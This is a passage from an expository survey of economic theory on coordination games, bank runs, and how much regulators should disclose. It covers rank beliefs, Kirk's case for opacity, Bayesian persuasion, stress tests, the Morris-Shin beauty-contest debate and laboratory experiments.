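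This means a crisis can start before the fundamentals reach a level that would guarantee one. In another of the paper's examples, the common shock is normal but nobody knows its variance. The highest rank belief anyone can have is then about 0.738 and, by symmetry, the lowest is about 0.262. A majority therefore withdraws whenever the average return is below 0.262, with or without a large shock. If the average return is between 0.262 and 0.5, a majority withdraws after a large enough shock but may well stay otherwise. If it stays above 0.5, the theorem never implies that a majority withdraws, however large the shock, though it can still imply that the minority whose own returns are below 0.5 will withdraw.

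These predictions lie between two older ones. If everyone knew the average return exactly, nothing would force people out until it fell below 0. In a standard global game with very little private noise, they would leave as soon as it fell below 0.5, and come back as soon as it recovered.

Correa and colleagues compare two ways of reaching the same level of grievance. In the mirror image of their example, an institution is losing support and the average return falls from 0.7 to 0.3, with σ = 0.1, either in one step (a common shock of −4) or in two (shocks of −2 each). In the two-step case, everyone learns the average return after the first step.

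If the fall happens in one step, the equation for the cutoff has a single solution, at a shock of about −3.8, and about 58 per cent of people withdraw. If it happens in two steps, about 4 per cent withdraw after the first. After the second, there are several equilibria, and in the best of them only about a quarter withdraw. The average return is 0.3 either way, and private shocks create the same spread of individual returns around it. Past returns do not directly affect anyone's payoff, so the suddenness of the fall matters only because it changes what people believe about one another.

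With normal shocks, the result is roughly the opposite. In the same example with a standard normal common shock, a one-step fall to 0.3 makes only about 0.1 per cent of people withdraw, because nearly everyone thinks others have been luckier. After two steps, nearly everyone withdraws in one equilibrium and nearly everyone stays in another. Correa and colleagues prove the general version for protests, showing that with normal shocks, the larger the shock that produces a given level of grievance, the smaller the share of people who are certain to protest. Choosing normal distributions for convenience therefore also affects whether sudden shocks are dangerous in the model.

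Morris and Yildiz simulate the difference over time, assuming that people keep doing what the majority did in the previous period for as long as this is rationalizable. In a simulation with σ = 0.01, the average return falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Almost everybody stays throughout if the fall is gradual, but support drops to almost nothing and does not return if it happens all at once. Similarly, a large improvement can bring people back, but only if it lifts the average return above one half. In their longer simulation, a large positive shock that leaves the average return below that level has no visible effect. Morris and Yildiz conclude that it is best to avoid large negative shocks in good times, and to have good news arrive in one large shock once the fundamentals have improved.

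The two-step case also depends on disclosure, because people treat the second fall as a small shock only if they all know that the average return had already dropped to 0.5. If nobody had reported this, and people could only compare their present return with the original 0.7, the two common shocks would combine into one with a wider Cauchy distribution. Ignoring anything they learned from their own return in between, someone with a total shock of −4 would expect about 35 per cent of others to be worse off, and with a return of 0.3 they would have to withdraw. In this model, regular public reports protect a slowly declining institution because they divide one large surprise into several small ones.

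### Less common knowledge after a shock

Morris and Yildiz begin with a July 2012 speech in which Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Many commentators credit the speech with moving the eurozone from a bad equilibrium to a good one. The usual explanation for such episodes is that a public event creates something close to common knowledge, so people can switch at the same moment. The same explanation is often given for the panic that followed the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

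Morris and Yildiz doubt that people know more about each other's beliefs after an event like that. They think a large shock is more likely to leave people unsure whether others are more or less optimistic than they are. On their account, the equilibrium shifts because there is less common knowledge than before. A large shock with fat tails makes the shift the only rationalizable outcome for a majority, whereas a public signal that restores several equilibria only makes it possible.

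The two explanations imply different rank beliefs, so surveys could help to tell them apart. If a public event has created near-common knowledge, people close to withdrawing should be confident about what others will do. If it has worked through fat tails, they should have little idea whether they are more or less worried than average. Speed is another possible test, and researchers have looked for its effects in data on protests and on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed price.

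The theory needs common shocks with fatter tails than private ones. Fat tails are well documented for changes in output, prices, exchange rates and the returns on financial assets. They also arise when people are unsure how the world works, for example when a common shock is normal but its variance is unknown. After a very large shock, people conclude that the variance is higher than they thought and attribute more of the shock to the common part. Correa and colleagues add that grievances can inherit fat tails from economic conditions, or develop them by growing in proportion to their existing level.

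The claim that private shocks have thinner tails is harder to support. Morris and Yildiz argue that people can learn the distribution of private shocks by comparing many individuals, while they have only one history of common shocks. But private shocks are usually much larger in economic data. They cite a standard deviation of about 0.02 for changes in GDP and 0.45 for shocks to the productivity of individual firms. If these were the two shocks in the model, only an extraordinarily large common shock would have the predicted effect.

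Morris and Yildiz therefore suggest treating the private part as each person's error in observing the fundamentals. The theory then requires only that people understand how their own information can go wrong better than they understand what can happen to the economy. That seems plausible for depositors who all read the same kind of financial statements, but less so for protesters who must judge the public mood from their own friends.

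## Irreversible failure and how much to disclose

Kirk's second argument for opacity does not depend on extreme signals. The belief that people share after a public report can move a long way without any effect and then cross a point at which everybody leaves. If an institution cannot recover from the failure that follows, later good news comes too late. Kirk concludes that more precise information makes collapse more likely, and that such an institution needs some opacity to survive.

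### The claim and its proof

Let b be the shared belief that the institution is sound, expressed as a probability. Kirk defines information as "weaponized" if there is a trigger belief just below which people's actions cause failure in the next period with at least some fixed probability, and just above which they carry no such risk. More opacity means garbling the public signal, which leaves the average belief unchanged but keeps beliefs closer to that average. An equilibrium is "limit-viable" if the chance of failure before any given date goes to zero as the noise vanishes.

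The argument depends on Lemma 1, under which the chance of survival is a concave function of the belief b near the trigger. The value of a concave function at the average of two beliefs is at least the average of its values at those beliefs. Precise news replaces one intermediate belief with several more extreme ones that have the same average, so if Lemma 1 holds, the news could lower the chance of survival but not raise it.

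Kirk derives three theorems from this. The first is that maximal transparency gives the lowest chance of survival of any comparable policy, so every limit-viable equilibrium needs some opacity. The second is that some games have no limit-viable equilibrium under maximal transparency but do have one when opacity is high enough. The third is that people who choose the level of opacity together before playing such a game will always choose some opacity.

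But Lemma 1 is false for the jump in the definition, because a function that jumps in the middle of an interval is not concave there. Suppose survival is certain when b is at least 0.6 and impossible when b is lower. At b = 0.59 the institution fails, but a report that moves b to either 0.55 or 0.63 with equal probability gives it an even chance of surviving.

The proof in the appendix replaces the jump with a kink, where the survival function has a smaller slope on the left than on the right. This makes the function convex there, like the bottom of a letter V, but Kirk treats it as concave. Kirk's verbal description fits the opposite kink, with survival rising steeply below the trigger and levelling off above it, which would be concave at the trigger. If survival is also flat at very low beliefs, however, the function is convex where the rise begins, and information helps there. Concavity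 near the trigger also would not be enough for Theorem 1, because a very precise report moves beliefs close to 0 or 1, far from the trigger.

Theorem 2 relies on the same two-person example as the argument about extreme signals. In that example, "always stay" is an equilibrium however precise the signals are. This equilibrium is limit-viable, so a limit-viable equilibrium can exist even under full transparency. "Always withdraw" is also an equilibrium at every level of precision, because one departure destroys the institution and a second makes no difference. Making the signals less precise therefore does not create the good equilibrium or remove the bad one.

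Theorem 3 has a separate problem, because its proof assumes that people earn more whenever the institution is more likely to survive. In the repaired version of the example, where withdrawing yields 0.3, precise information makes the institution fail half the time but raises each person's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.65, the average of 1 and 0.3. These two people would therefore choose transparency, even though the theorem's conditions hold.

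Kirk also applies the argument to a colonial power that decides how much to extract from a colony and how noisy its own information about the colony's stability should be. The colony does not act strategically. Kirk argues that the ruler prefers noisy information, but David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that a lone decision-maker cannot gain by adding noise to its own information, since it can always ignore what it learns. Noise can help the ruler only if someone else would act on the information.

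### A trigger belief of 0.6

Part of the claim holds. Suppose everyone stays if b is at least 0.6, and everyone leaves if b is lower, which destroys the institution. A regulator can find out whether the institution is sound and must decide in advance what to reveal.

If the prior belief is 0.7, silence guarantees survival. Full disclosure moves the belief to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 otherwise, so the chance of survival falls to 0.7. If the prior is 0.5, silence guarantees failure and full disclosure gives a 0.5 chance of survival. The regulator can do better by passing every sound institution and two thirds of the weak ones. People who see a pass then hold a belief of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6, just enough to make them stay, and 83 per cent of institutions pass.

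| Prior belief | Survival with silence | Survival with full disclosure | Survival with the best signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 (silence) |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Opacity thus protects institutions that people already trust, while disclosure helps those they already doubt. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, provide the general method for choosing what to disclose. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prior probability of guilt is 30 per cent. If the investigation fully revealed who was guilty, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent, so the judge convicts 60 per cent, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed it.

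The only constraint on the prosecutor is that the judge's possible beliefs must average to the prior. The prosecutor's best attainable expected payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff function. For the institution, this curve rises in a straight line from 0 at b = 0 to 1 at b = 0.6, then stays flat. Silence is best wherever the curve and the survival function coincide. This includes every prior from 0.6 upwards, where survival is already certain and news can only make it less likely.

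In a single round, the reversed value of information depends on people switching abruptly from one action to another. Kirk attributes it to irreversibility rather than to coordination, but the judge's payoff function has the same shape, and nothing in that example is irreversible.

### Before and after the news is known

The regulator in this example chooses a policy before knowing what it will reveal, whereas making news more precise when it is already good or bad strengthens its effect. Suppose the prior is 0.7 and the regulator runs a test that is correct with probability a for both sound and weak institutions. At a = 0.6, a bad result lowers the belief only to about 0.61, and everyone stays. At a = 0.65, it lowers the belief to about 0.56, and everyone leaves. An institution that receives a bad result would therefore be better off with the less accurate test.

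Averaged over both possible results, the chance of survival falls from 1 at a = 0.6 to 0.56 at a = 0.65, then rises to 0.62 at a = 0.8 and 0.7 for a perfect test. Survival is least likely when the test is only just accurate enough for people to act on a bad result. Contrary to Theorem 1, full transparency is therefore not the worst policy, even where silence is best.

Irreversibility matters when news arrives gradually. Suppose that the truth comes out in many small pieces and people leave as soon as the belief drops below 0.6. Starting from 0.7, the belief either reaches 1 or falls to 0.6 first. Because possible future beliefs average to the present one, the chance that it falls to 0.6 first is (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.6), or 75 per cent. A quarter of institutions therefore survive, compared with 70 per cent if the regulator reveals everything at once, and all the additional failures are sound institutions.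 If people could return when the belief recovered, those institutions would regain their supporters.

A bank run need not be irreversible. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), a bad public signal can cause a run on a bank with good fundamentals. The bank suspends payments once withdrawals exceed its cash, a receiver examines it, and it reopens with its loans intact if it is strong enough. Depositors who had to wait get their money back and lose only some convenience. But a run still destroys a middle range of solvent banks, so suspension reduces the harm from a misleading signal without removing it.

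### Whether survival is worth having

In the trigger example, full disclosure saves every sound institution. The additional institutions that survive without disclosure are all weak, and keeping them open is inefficient if they ought to close. In the dynamic model of *Disclosures, Rollover Risk, and Debt Runs* (Carré, 2019), opacity makes runs less likely if and only if fundamentals are strong, but transparency can be more efficient even when it leads to more runs.

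The case for opacity is stronger when weak banks are still worth keeping. *Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2012) models such banks with payoffs like those of the linear game. Suppose that strong banks earn 14 per cent and weak ones 4 per cent if nobody withdraws, and that withdrawals reduce the return of those who stay by up to 20 percentage points. Investors who expect half of the others to leave will then stay only if the expected return before withdrawals is at least 10 per cent.

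If 70 per cent of banks are strong and investors cannot tell which, each bank has an expected return of 11 per cent and all survive. Disclosure would cause runs on the weak banks and lower the average return across all banks to 9.8 per cent. If only half are strong, the expected return is 9 per cent and investors run on every bank if the regulator stays silent. Disclosure then saves the strong half, and the average return is 7 per cent. The regulator should therefore stay silent in normal times and disclose in a crisis. Bouvard and colleagues relate this to the European stress tests of July 2010. Spain wanted to publish the results because it thought investors were too pessimistic about its banks, while Germany, whose economy was in better shape, was reluctant.

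Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on runs. Disclosure can stop banks from sharing risks, because nobody will insure a bank against a loss that has already been revealed. Some disclosure may still be necessary for banks to share risks at all. In their earlier working paper, the best policy is no disclosure in normal times and partial disclosure in bad times.

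Banks can also publish information themselves. Quigley and Walther (2017), in *Inside and outside information*, find that a better public stress test can make the strongest banks stop publishing, since they expect to pass anyway. Investors then have less reason to distrust a silent bank, so more banks stay silent, and a small improvement in the test can cause a large drop in what banks reveal. In a panic this can be useful, because the silence of strong banks protects weak ones, but the regulator's test must be informative enough to keep the strong banks silent.

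### Planning for the worst response

The trigger example assumes that people stay whenever the shared belief reaches 0.6. But with common beliefs, staying and leaving are often both equilibria, and a regulator who fears a run cannot count on the better one. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2024) studies a regulator who assumes that people will choose the most damaging strategies that are still rationalizable. Its model is a version of the threshold game in which people also have private signals.

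The table shows the difference this makes in the running example, with c = 1/2, a flat prior and normally distributed private noise of 0.1. It lists the strengths at which a bank fails after various announcements.

| Regulator announces | Worst response: bank fails if θ is | Best response: bank fails if θ is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 or less | 0.5 or less |
| Whether θ is above 0 | almost 0.5 or less | 0 or less |
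| Whether θ is above 0.31 | 0.31 or less | 0.31 or less |
| The exact value of θ | 1 or less | 0 or less |

Announcing that a bank is not hopeless achieves almost nothing in the worst case, because the depositor at the cutoff already knows that θ is well above 0. A test with a pass mark of 0.31 is more informative. Suppose depositors feared that all banks up to 0.45 would fail. The depositor at the corresponding cutoff would have a signal of about 0.44 and, without the test, would put the chance of failure at 55 per cent. A pass rules out every strength up to 0.31, which lowers that chance to just under 50 per cent. That depositor stays, so the fear is not self-fulfilling. The same is true for every other collapse point above 0.31.

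Better private information raises the lowest pass mark that works. With private noise of 0.01, that mark is about 0.47, so the test saves hardly any banks that would otherwise have failed.

Inostroza and Pavan prove that an optimal policy makes everyone take the same action after every announcement. The regulator can take any policy and add a statement of whether the bank would survive the worst response to it. If it would survive, people can rule out exactly the cases in which staying would have lost them money, so staying becomes the only rationalizable action. Everyone can then predict what others will do, but they must still disagree about how strong the bank is. Some stay because they think the bank would survive even a full run, and others stay because they expect the first group to stay. This reasoning would fail if a report gave everyone the same belief about θ.

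A pass or fail grade is enough if higher private signals are always better news about θ, meaning that no announcement can change who is more optimistic than whom. Otherwise extra detail can help. In one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, suppose that people stay only if they think the bank is at least 52 per cent likely to survive. After a bare pass, everyone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the bank could survive a full run, so a run remains possible. The regulator could also reveal whether the bank's strength is intermediate or extreme. One group's estimate then rises to 67 per cent if it is intermediate, and a different group's rises to 53 per cent if it is extreme. In either case that group stays, which makes it safe for the others to stay too.

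The best test may fail some banks that are stronger than others it passes. If private signals are precise and the test passes a wide range of banks just below the usual critical state, people can become nearly certain that everyone knows the bank is in that range, and panic can then sustain itself. Passing several narrow, separate ranges avoids this. A single pass mark is optimal if, among other conditions, the regulator's benefit from saving a bank rises quickly enough with the bank's strength.

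A regulator can also vary how many people receive the news. *Informational Breadth, Epistemic Depth, and Fragility* (Balasubramaniam, 2026) studies two people who each learn with probability p whether a bank is safe or fragile. In one numerical case, staying is the only rationalizable action when p is between 30 and 60 per cent. If p is lower, an uninformed person cannot be confident enough that the other has seen reassuring news. If p is higher, someone who learns that the bank is fragile expects the other to know it too, and both may run. Letting informed people confirm to each other that they are informed raises the upper limit but not the lower one.

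More shared information can also be better by this standard. In a two-depositor example from *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026), making the depositors' signals more correlated eliminates the worst equilibrium, and with it the largest expected run.

### The timely disaster alert

The regulator in these models makes one announcement, before anyone acts. If people can choose when to withdraw, a later announcement can do more. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, propose an alert that the regulator issues at a set time if and only if disaster has become inevitable, either because the fundamentals are too weak or because too many people have already withdrawn.

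Their simplest example has two people and two periods. The institution is hopeless, fragile or safe, and a fragile one fails if either person withdraws. Someone who withdraws at once gets 1. Someone who never withdraws gets 2 if the institution survives and 0 if it fails. Someone who waits and then withdraws also gets 1 if it survives, but loses a small amount k if it fails. Suppose the institution has a 10 per cent chance of being hopeless, an 80 per cent chance of being fragile and a 10 per cent chance of being safe, and k is 0.05.

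Nobody would wait and then withdraw regardless of the regulator's announcement, since withdrawing at once would be better. Nobody would stay after an alert, because failure is then certain. So anyone who waits will stay unless there is an alert. Even if one person fears that the other will withdraw immediately, waiting pays 2 if the institution is safe and 0.95 otherwise, for an average of 1.055, which is more than the 1 from withdrawing now. Both therefore wait, and since an alert follows only if the institution is hopeless, both stay in every other case. The argument works for any k below 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

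People who hear no alert learn only that the institution can still survive. Announcing this at the start would not have prevented a run, because each person could still withdraw for fear that others would. The delay matters because anyone who intended to withdraw anyway would have done so immediately rather than take a loss by waiting. The alert must also reflect withdrawals that have already happened. If it depended only on the fundamentals, people who waited could hear no alert and stay even though earlier withdrawals had already doomed the institution.

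Basak and Zhou prove the result for a large population under two assumptions. People must lose little by waiting briefly, and everyone, whatever their private signal, must see at least some minimum chance, ε, that the institution would survive even if everyone withdrew. They also require each person to see some chance that the institution is hopeless. An early announcement that it is not hopeless would remove that doubt and stop the mechanism from working. Normally distributed private signals violate the assumption about ε, because a person with a bad enough signal thinks the institution is almost certainly too weak to survive a full withdrawal, but Basak and Zhou show that the alert still eliminates panic in the limit.

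How soon the alert must come depends on the case. In their model of sovereign debt, default can happen only when the debt matures, so waiting costs investors only a little interest. With an interest rate of 5 per cent a year and ε of 1 per cent, an alert within about 74 days is soon enough. In their model of a bank, the bank can fail as soon as an expected shock arrives, and those who withdraw before the shock do better than those who withdraw after it. Suppose staying with a surviving bank pays 1.05, withdrawing in time pays 1 and withdrawing too late pays 0.8. If ε is 5 per cent and the shock is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 90 days, the guarantee requires an alert within about 28 hours. If the shock has already hit, even an immediate alert may be too late.

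Basak and Zhou compare their policy to the United States bank stress test of 2009. Regulators announced the test on 10 February and published the results 86 days later, on 7 May. Several studies credit the test with restoring confidence. But depositors in the example above might not have waited that long, so the alert may not explain the test's success.

### What the discloser has to promise

All these policies depend on what people think the regulator will do once it knows the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender chooses a test publicly and reports the result truthfully. They show that the outcome is the same even if the sender can conceal results, as long as people know which test it ran and any evidence it publishes is genuine. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes other cases where selective disclosure achieves this outcome, because people take the selection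 into account and respond to silence with the action the sender likes least.

Without verifiable evidence, the regulator has an incentive to abandon the best policy in the trigger example. At a prior of 0.5, that policy requires it to fail a third of the weak institutions, but once it finds a weak one, it would rather pass it. If people expect this, they learn nothing from a pass, their belief stays at 0.5, and the chance of survival drops from 83 per cent to zero.

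Bouvard and colleagues identify a similar temptation in a policy of disclosing only during crises. If the regulator knows the average quality of banks before investors do, investors will infer that it is low when disclosure starts, so the regulator prefers to wait. One solution is to let an independent body follow the same disclosure rule in good times and bad. Less transparency under such a rule makes runs rarer, but each run affects more banks. In their version published in 2015, the commitment problem can lead to too much opacity. *Rollover risk and stress test credibility* considers supervisors who can distort results at a cost. If that cost is too low for investors to believe reassuring figures about the whole system, the supervisor has to publish results for individual banks and accept runs on some of them.

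Inostroza and Pavan's model makes the demanding assumption that the regulator commits to a policy before the fundamentals are determined. With the pass mark at 0.31, a bank with a strength of 0.25 would survive if the regulator passed it, because everyone would stay. But if people expect the regulator to pass every bank above 0, the worst response again brings down nearly all banks with strengths up to 0.5.

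Basak and Zhou also assume commitment, but their regulator has less reason to break its promise because it cares only about preventing disaster, and by the time an alert is due, nothing it says can prevent one. A real supervisor might still keep quiet to postpone a failure or avoid blame. The supervisor would also need to know the institution's strength and how many people had already left. In the model, a false alarm makes everyone who has waited withdraw, which can destroy an institution that would have survived. The policy can still work if some alerts are missed, but if too many are, people no longer have a reason to wait.

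## The dispute over whether public information lowers welfare

The best-known economic argument against public information comes from a model in which nothing can collapse. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin describe people who each try to choose a number close to both θ, the true state of the economy, and the numbers other people choose. Economists call such models beauty contests, after Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a competition in which entrants win by picking the faces other entrants will pick.

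The paper attracted attention because it seemed to imply that central banks and statistical offices sometimes publish too much. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly ones was thought to make financial markets too volatile.

### Why people overweight the public signal

A person who chooses the number a receives

−(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(L − L̄),

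where L is the average squared distance between a and everyone else's choice, L̄ is the population average of L, and r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching others. Subtracting L̄ makes the matching part a zero-sum contest, because anyone who matches better than average gains only what others lose. Average welfare therefore depends only on how close people's choices are to θ.

The best choice is (1 − r) times one's estimate of θ plus r times one's estimate of the average choice. Suppose everyone puts weight k on their private signal x and 1 − k on the public signal z. Private errors cancel, so the average choice is kθ + (1 − k)z. A person's estimate of θ is (βx + αz)/(α + β), which means that x gets a weight of (1 − r + rk)β/(α + β) in their best choice. In equilibrium this equals k, and solving for k gives

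**weight on x = β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)), weight on z = α/(α + β(1 − r)).**

Someone who cared only about θ would give the public signal z a weight of α/(α + β). People who also want to match others behave as if private signals were only 1 − r times as precise as they are. If the two signals are equally precise and r = 3/4, the public signal gets a weight of 80 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

The extra weight comes from higher-order beliefs. For the earlier depositor with x = 0.2 and z = 0.8, these ran 0.5, 0.65, 0.725 and so on towards z. In the beauty contest with r = 3/4, the best choice is a weighted average of this whole sequence, which comes to 0.68. Morris and Shin call this overreaction, but nobody is making a mistake. (Experimenters have since measured how much weight people actually give to public signals.)

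### When more precision does harm

The mean squared distance between people's choices and θ is

(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))².

Differentiating with respect to α shows that more precise public information increases this error, and so lowers welfare, exactly when

**α < β(1 − r)(2r − 1).**

The right-hand side is positive only if r is above one half, so people must care more about matching others than about matching θ. More precise private information always raises welfare. The figures below use private noise of 0.1 (β = 100) and r = 3/4.

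| Precision of public signal (α) | Weight on z that minimises error | Weight on z in equilibrium | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.100 |
| 5 | 5% | 17% | 0.112 |
| 12.5 | 11% | 33% | 0.115 |
| 25 | 20% | 50% | 0.112 |
| 50 | 33% | 67% | 0.100 |
| 100 | 50% | 80% | 0.082 |

The mean squared error is a quadratic function of the weight on z, so it is symmetric around the best weight. Giving z twice the best weight therefore produces the same error as ignoring it, and giving it more than twice is worse. At α = 50 the equilibrium weight is double the best weight, so the error is back to 0.1. When the public signal is very imprecise, people give it about 1/(1 − r) times the best weight, which is more than double only if r exceeds one half.

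### Svensson's reply

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with the same main title, accepts the model but disputes its implications. The expression (1 − r)(2r − 1) is zero at r = 1/2 and r = 1, and it peaks at r = 3/4, where it equals 1/8. Making the public signal more precise can therefore lower welfare only if that signal is less than one eighth as precise as each person's private signal. At r = 5/8 or r = 7/8, the threshold falls to about one eleventh.

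Svensson thinks this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any private agent does. He cites Christina and David Romer's finding that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. But the factor of eight is a ratio of noise variances. The ratio of standard deviations is about 2.8, which seems less far-fetched for a preliminary statistic or an official's opinion about share prices.

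Svensson also compares having a public signal with having none. Welfare is higher with the signal whenever α is above β(2r − 1), which is always below β. A public signal as precise as a private one therefore raises welfare, whatever the value of r. In the table, such a signal reduces the typical error from 0.100 to 0.082. Svensson adds that a central bank never actually chooses between some public information and none, since some always exists.

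Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), but point out that the precision required of the public signal can still be high. At r = 0.95, for example, it must be at least 90 per cent as precise as a private signal to be worth having. Whether a particular announcement meets that standard is an empirical question.

Their other argument is that errors may not be independent. If the conventional wisdom is mistaken, private signals share an error, and the central bank's sources may contain it too. In their example, r is 0.5, so more public precision could do no harm if the errors were independent. The bank has two sources and can publish either its best estimate from both or only the source without the shared error. In one case, using both sources halves the variance of the public signal but raises the mean squared error of people's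 choices from 0.347 to 0.389, because the shared error reaches them through both the public and private signals.

The example depends on how much of the shared error the bank's source contains. Svensson finds it more sensible to assume that the source contains only as much as private signals do, which is half the amount in the example. The formula in the reply then gives an error of 0.2, so the bank should publish its best estimate after all. Morris and colleagues leave the right value open. They also worry that a central bank very good at shaping market beliefs will learn little from watching the market, because it will mostly see its own views reflected.

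### When private information is costly

In the models so far, people receive their private signals for free. Morris and Shin noted in their original paper that people who rely less on private information would also have less reason to pay for it. Colombo and Femminis (2008), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, find that when people must pay for private signals, more precise public information raises welfare whenever an extra unit of public precision costs no more than an extra unit of private precision.

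Ui (2014) sets out the mechanism in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*. If each unit of private precision costs the same amount, people buy it until α + (1 − r)β reaches a fixed level. Each extra unit of public precision therefore crowds out 1/(1 − r) units of private precision, or four units when r = 3/4.

Suppose r = 3/4 and people would buy a precision of 100 if there were no public signal. A public signal with α = 12.5 makes them buy only 50, and one with α = 25 makes them buy nothing. Their typical error rises from 0.10 to 0.16 and then to 0.20. Yet the average loss, including what people spend on information, falls from 0.0125 to 0.0113 and then to 0.0100, because they save more on information than they lose from worse decisions. A central bank that cared only about how well private decisions fit the economy would conclude that the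 public signal does harm.

Ui also shows that, among cost functions whose marginal cost never falls, only constant marginal costs guarantee this benefit for every r. If each extra unit of precision costs more than the last, people cut back less on private information when public information improves, and public information can again lower welfare. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, calculates the values of r above which harm is possible. If the cost rises with the square of precision, the threshold is 3/4 when welfare includes the cost of information and 1/4 when it does not. As costs rise more steeply, both thresholds approach the original one half. Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, provide the more general theory. According to Ui, they show that in a beauty contest crowding out can turn a harmful public signal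 into a beneficial one but never the reverse.

That holds when people choose how precise a signal to buy at a rising or constant marginal cost. Ui (2022), in *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, instead makes the cost proportional to the reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. Public information then crowds out private information so strongly that it can do harm at lower values of r than in Morris and Shin's model. But a small amount of public information always helps, because people who know very little would otherwise spend too much on finding out more. In the original model, by contrast, small amounts are the harmful ones when r is above one half.

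### When matching has social value

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, attribute the harm to the L̄ term in the payoffs. With this term, each person gains from matching others, but society as a whole does not. Without it, the public signal that does the most damage in the table, with α = 12.5, instead reduces the average loss from 0.0175 to 0.0100.

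Angeletos and Pavan find a similar benefit when investment is more profitable the more others invest. Investors then give public information too little weight, because each ignores how their own investment benefits the others, and more precise public information always raises welfare. Their analysis doesn't support every kind of disclosure, though. If a shock raises the private return to investment much more than the social return, better information about it, public or private, helps people make socially harmful investments.

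Even when matching counts toward welfare, its benefits can be very uneven. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2025) studies people who want to match particular others. It finds that public information always raises total welfare if everyone's desire to match is equally strong, but can lower it if a small, tightly connected core influences many people at the edge of the network.

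In Murayama's example, Bob and Carol care mostly about matching each other, while Ann cares mainly about θ but also wants to match Bob. Suppose Bob and Carol put a weight of 0.95 on matching each other and Ann puts 0.2 on matching Bob. The public signal is about one nineteenth as precise as a private one, so the best estimate of θ would give it a weight of 5 per cent, but Bob and Carol give it 51 per cent. Ann has to trade off matching Bob's noisy choice against staying close to θ, and her loss is about a third higher than without the signal. Bob and Carol gain from matching each other better, but seven or more people in Ann's position would together lose more than Bob and Carol gain.

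### Why the dispute settles little about runs

Lenders benefit from matching one another's choices, since they all do better if everyone renews a viable loan. By Angeletos and Pavan's reasoning, that would seem to favour public information. But their analysis covers only games that have a single equilibrium and let people adjust their choices by small amounts, whereas depositors either stay or withdraw, and a bank either survives or fails.

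Small errors in public information also have small effects in a beauty contest. If z falls by 0.01, each player's choice falls by less than 0.01. In the threshold game with α = 20, the same fall in z raised the cutoff by 0.049 because of the publicity multiplier, which could cause a bank close to the critical state to fail.

Svensson's reassurance about precise signals also doesn't carry over to the threshold game. With β = 100 and r = 3/4, extra public precision lowers welfare in the beauty contest only while α is below 12.5. In the threshold game, several equilibria become possible only when α exceeds about 25, so more precise public signals create the uncertainty there. At Svensson's benchmark of equal precision, α/√β is 10, about four times the highest value that guarantees a single equilibrium. At that ratio, if z is 0.5, nearly every bank with a strength between 0 and 1 survives in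 one equilibrium and fails in another.

In an extension that is closer to a bank run, Morris and Shin suppose that a policymaker cares only about the average choice, much as a bank's survival depends on total withdrawals. Because only private errors cancel out in the average, the policymaker would want people in a large population to give the public signal almost no weight, however precise it was.

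Morris and Shin chose the beauty contest partly because it has a single equilibrium however precise the signals are, which makes welfare easier to analyse than in global games. Szkup and Trevino (2015) find that results about information in coordination games depend on whether payoffs change continuously or jump. In *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, Angeletos and Pavan (2004) find that full transparency is best if there is only one equilibrium. If there are several, transparency helps investors coordinate on the bad equilibrium as well as the good one, and a policymaker may do better to remain deliberately ambiguous when the risk of the bad one is high.

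## Laboratory experiments with public and private signals

Nobody can observe how precise a real depositor's private information is, or what that depositor would have done without an announcement. In a laboratory, experimenters choose the signals and randomly assign participants different kinds of information, so any difference in behaviour between the groups is due to either the information or chance.

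### Fifteen students attack a peg

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared common with private information in a game based on Morris and Shin's 1998 currency model. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students. Students chose between options A and B, with no mention of currencies or attacks. Choosing A earned a guaranteed T points, where T was either 20 or 50. Choosing B earned Y points if enough of the group also chose it, and nothing otherwise.

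The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. In most sessions, an attack (option B) succeeded if at least 15(80 − Y)/60 people joined it, or ten people at Y = 40 and five at Y = 60. A high Y therefore means a weak peg, unlike a high θ. People attack when the number they see is above their cutoff, so a lower cutoff means more attacks.

In 13 sessions, everyone saw Y exactly. In the other 12, each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y. Each session had 16 rounds of ten decisions, and T changed after the eighth round. After each round, students learned the true values of Y, how many people had chosen B, and their own earnings.

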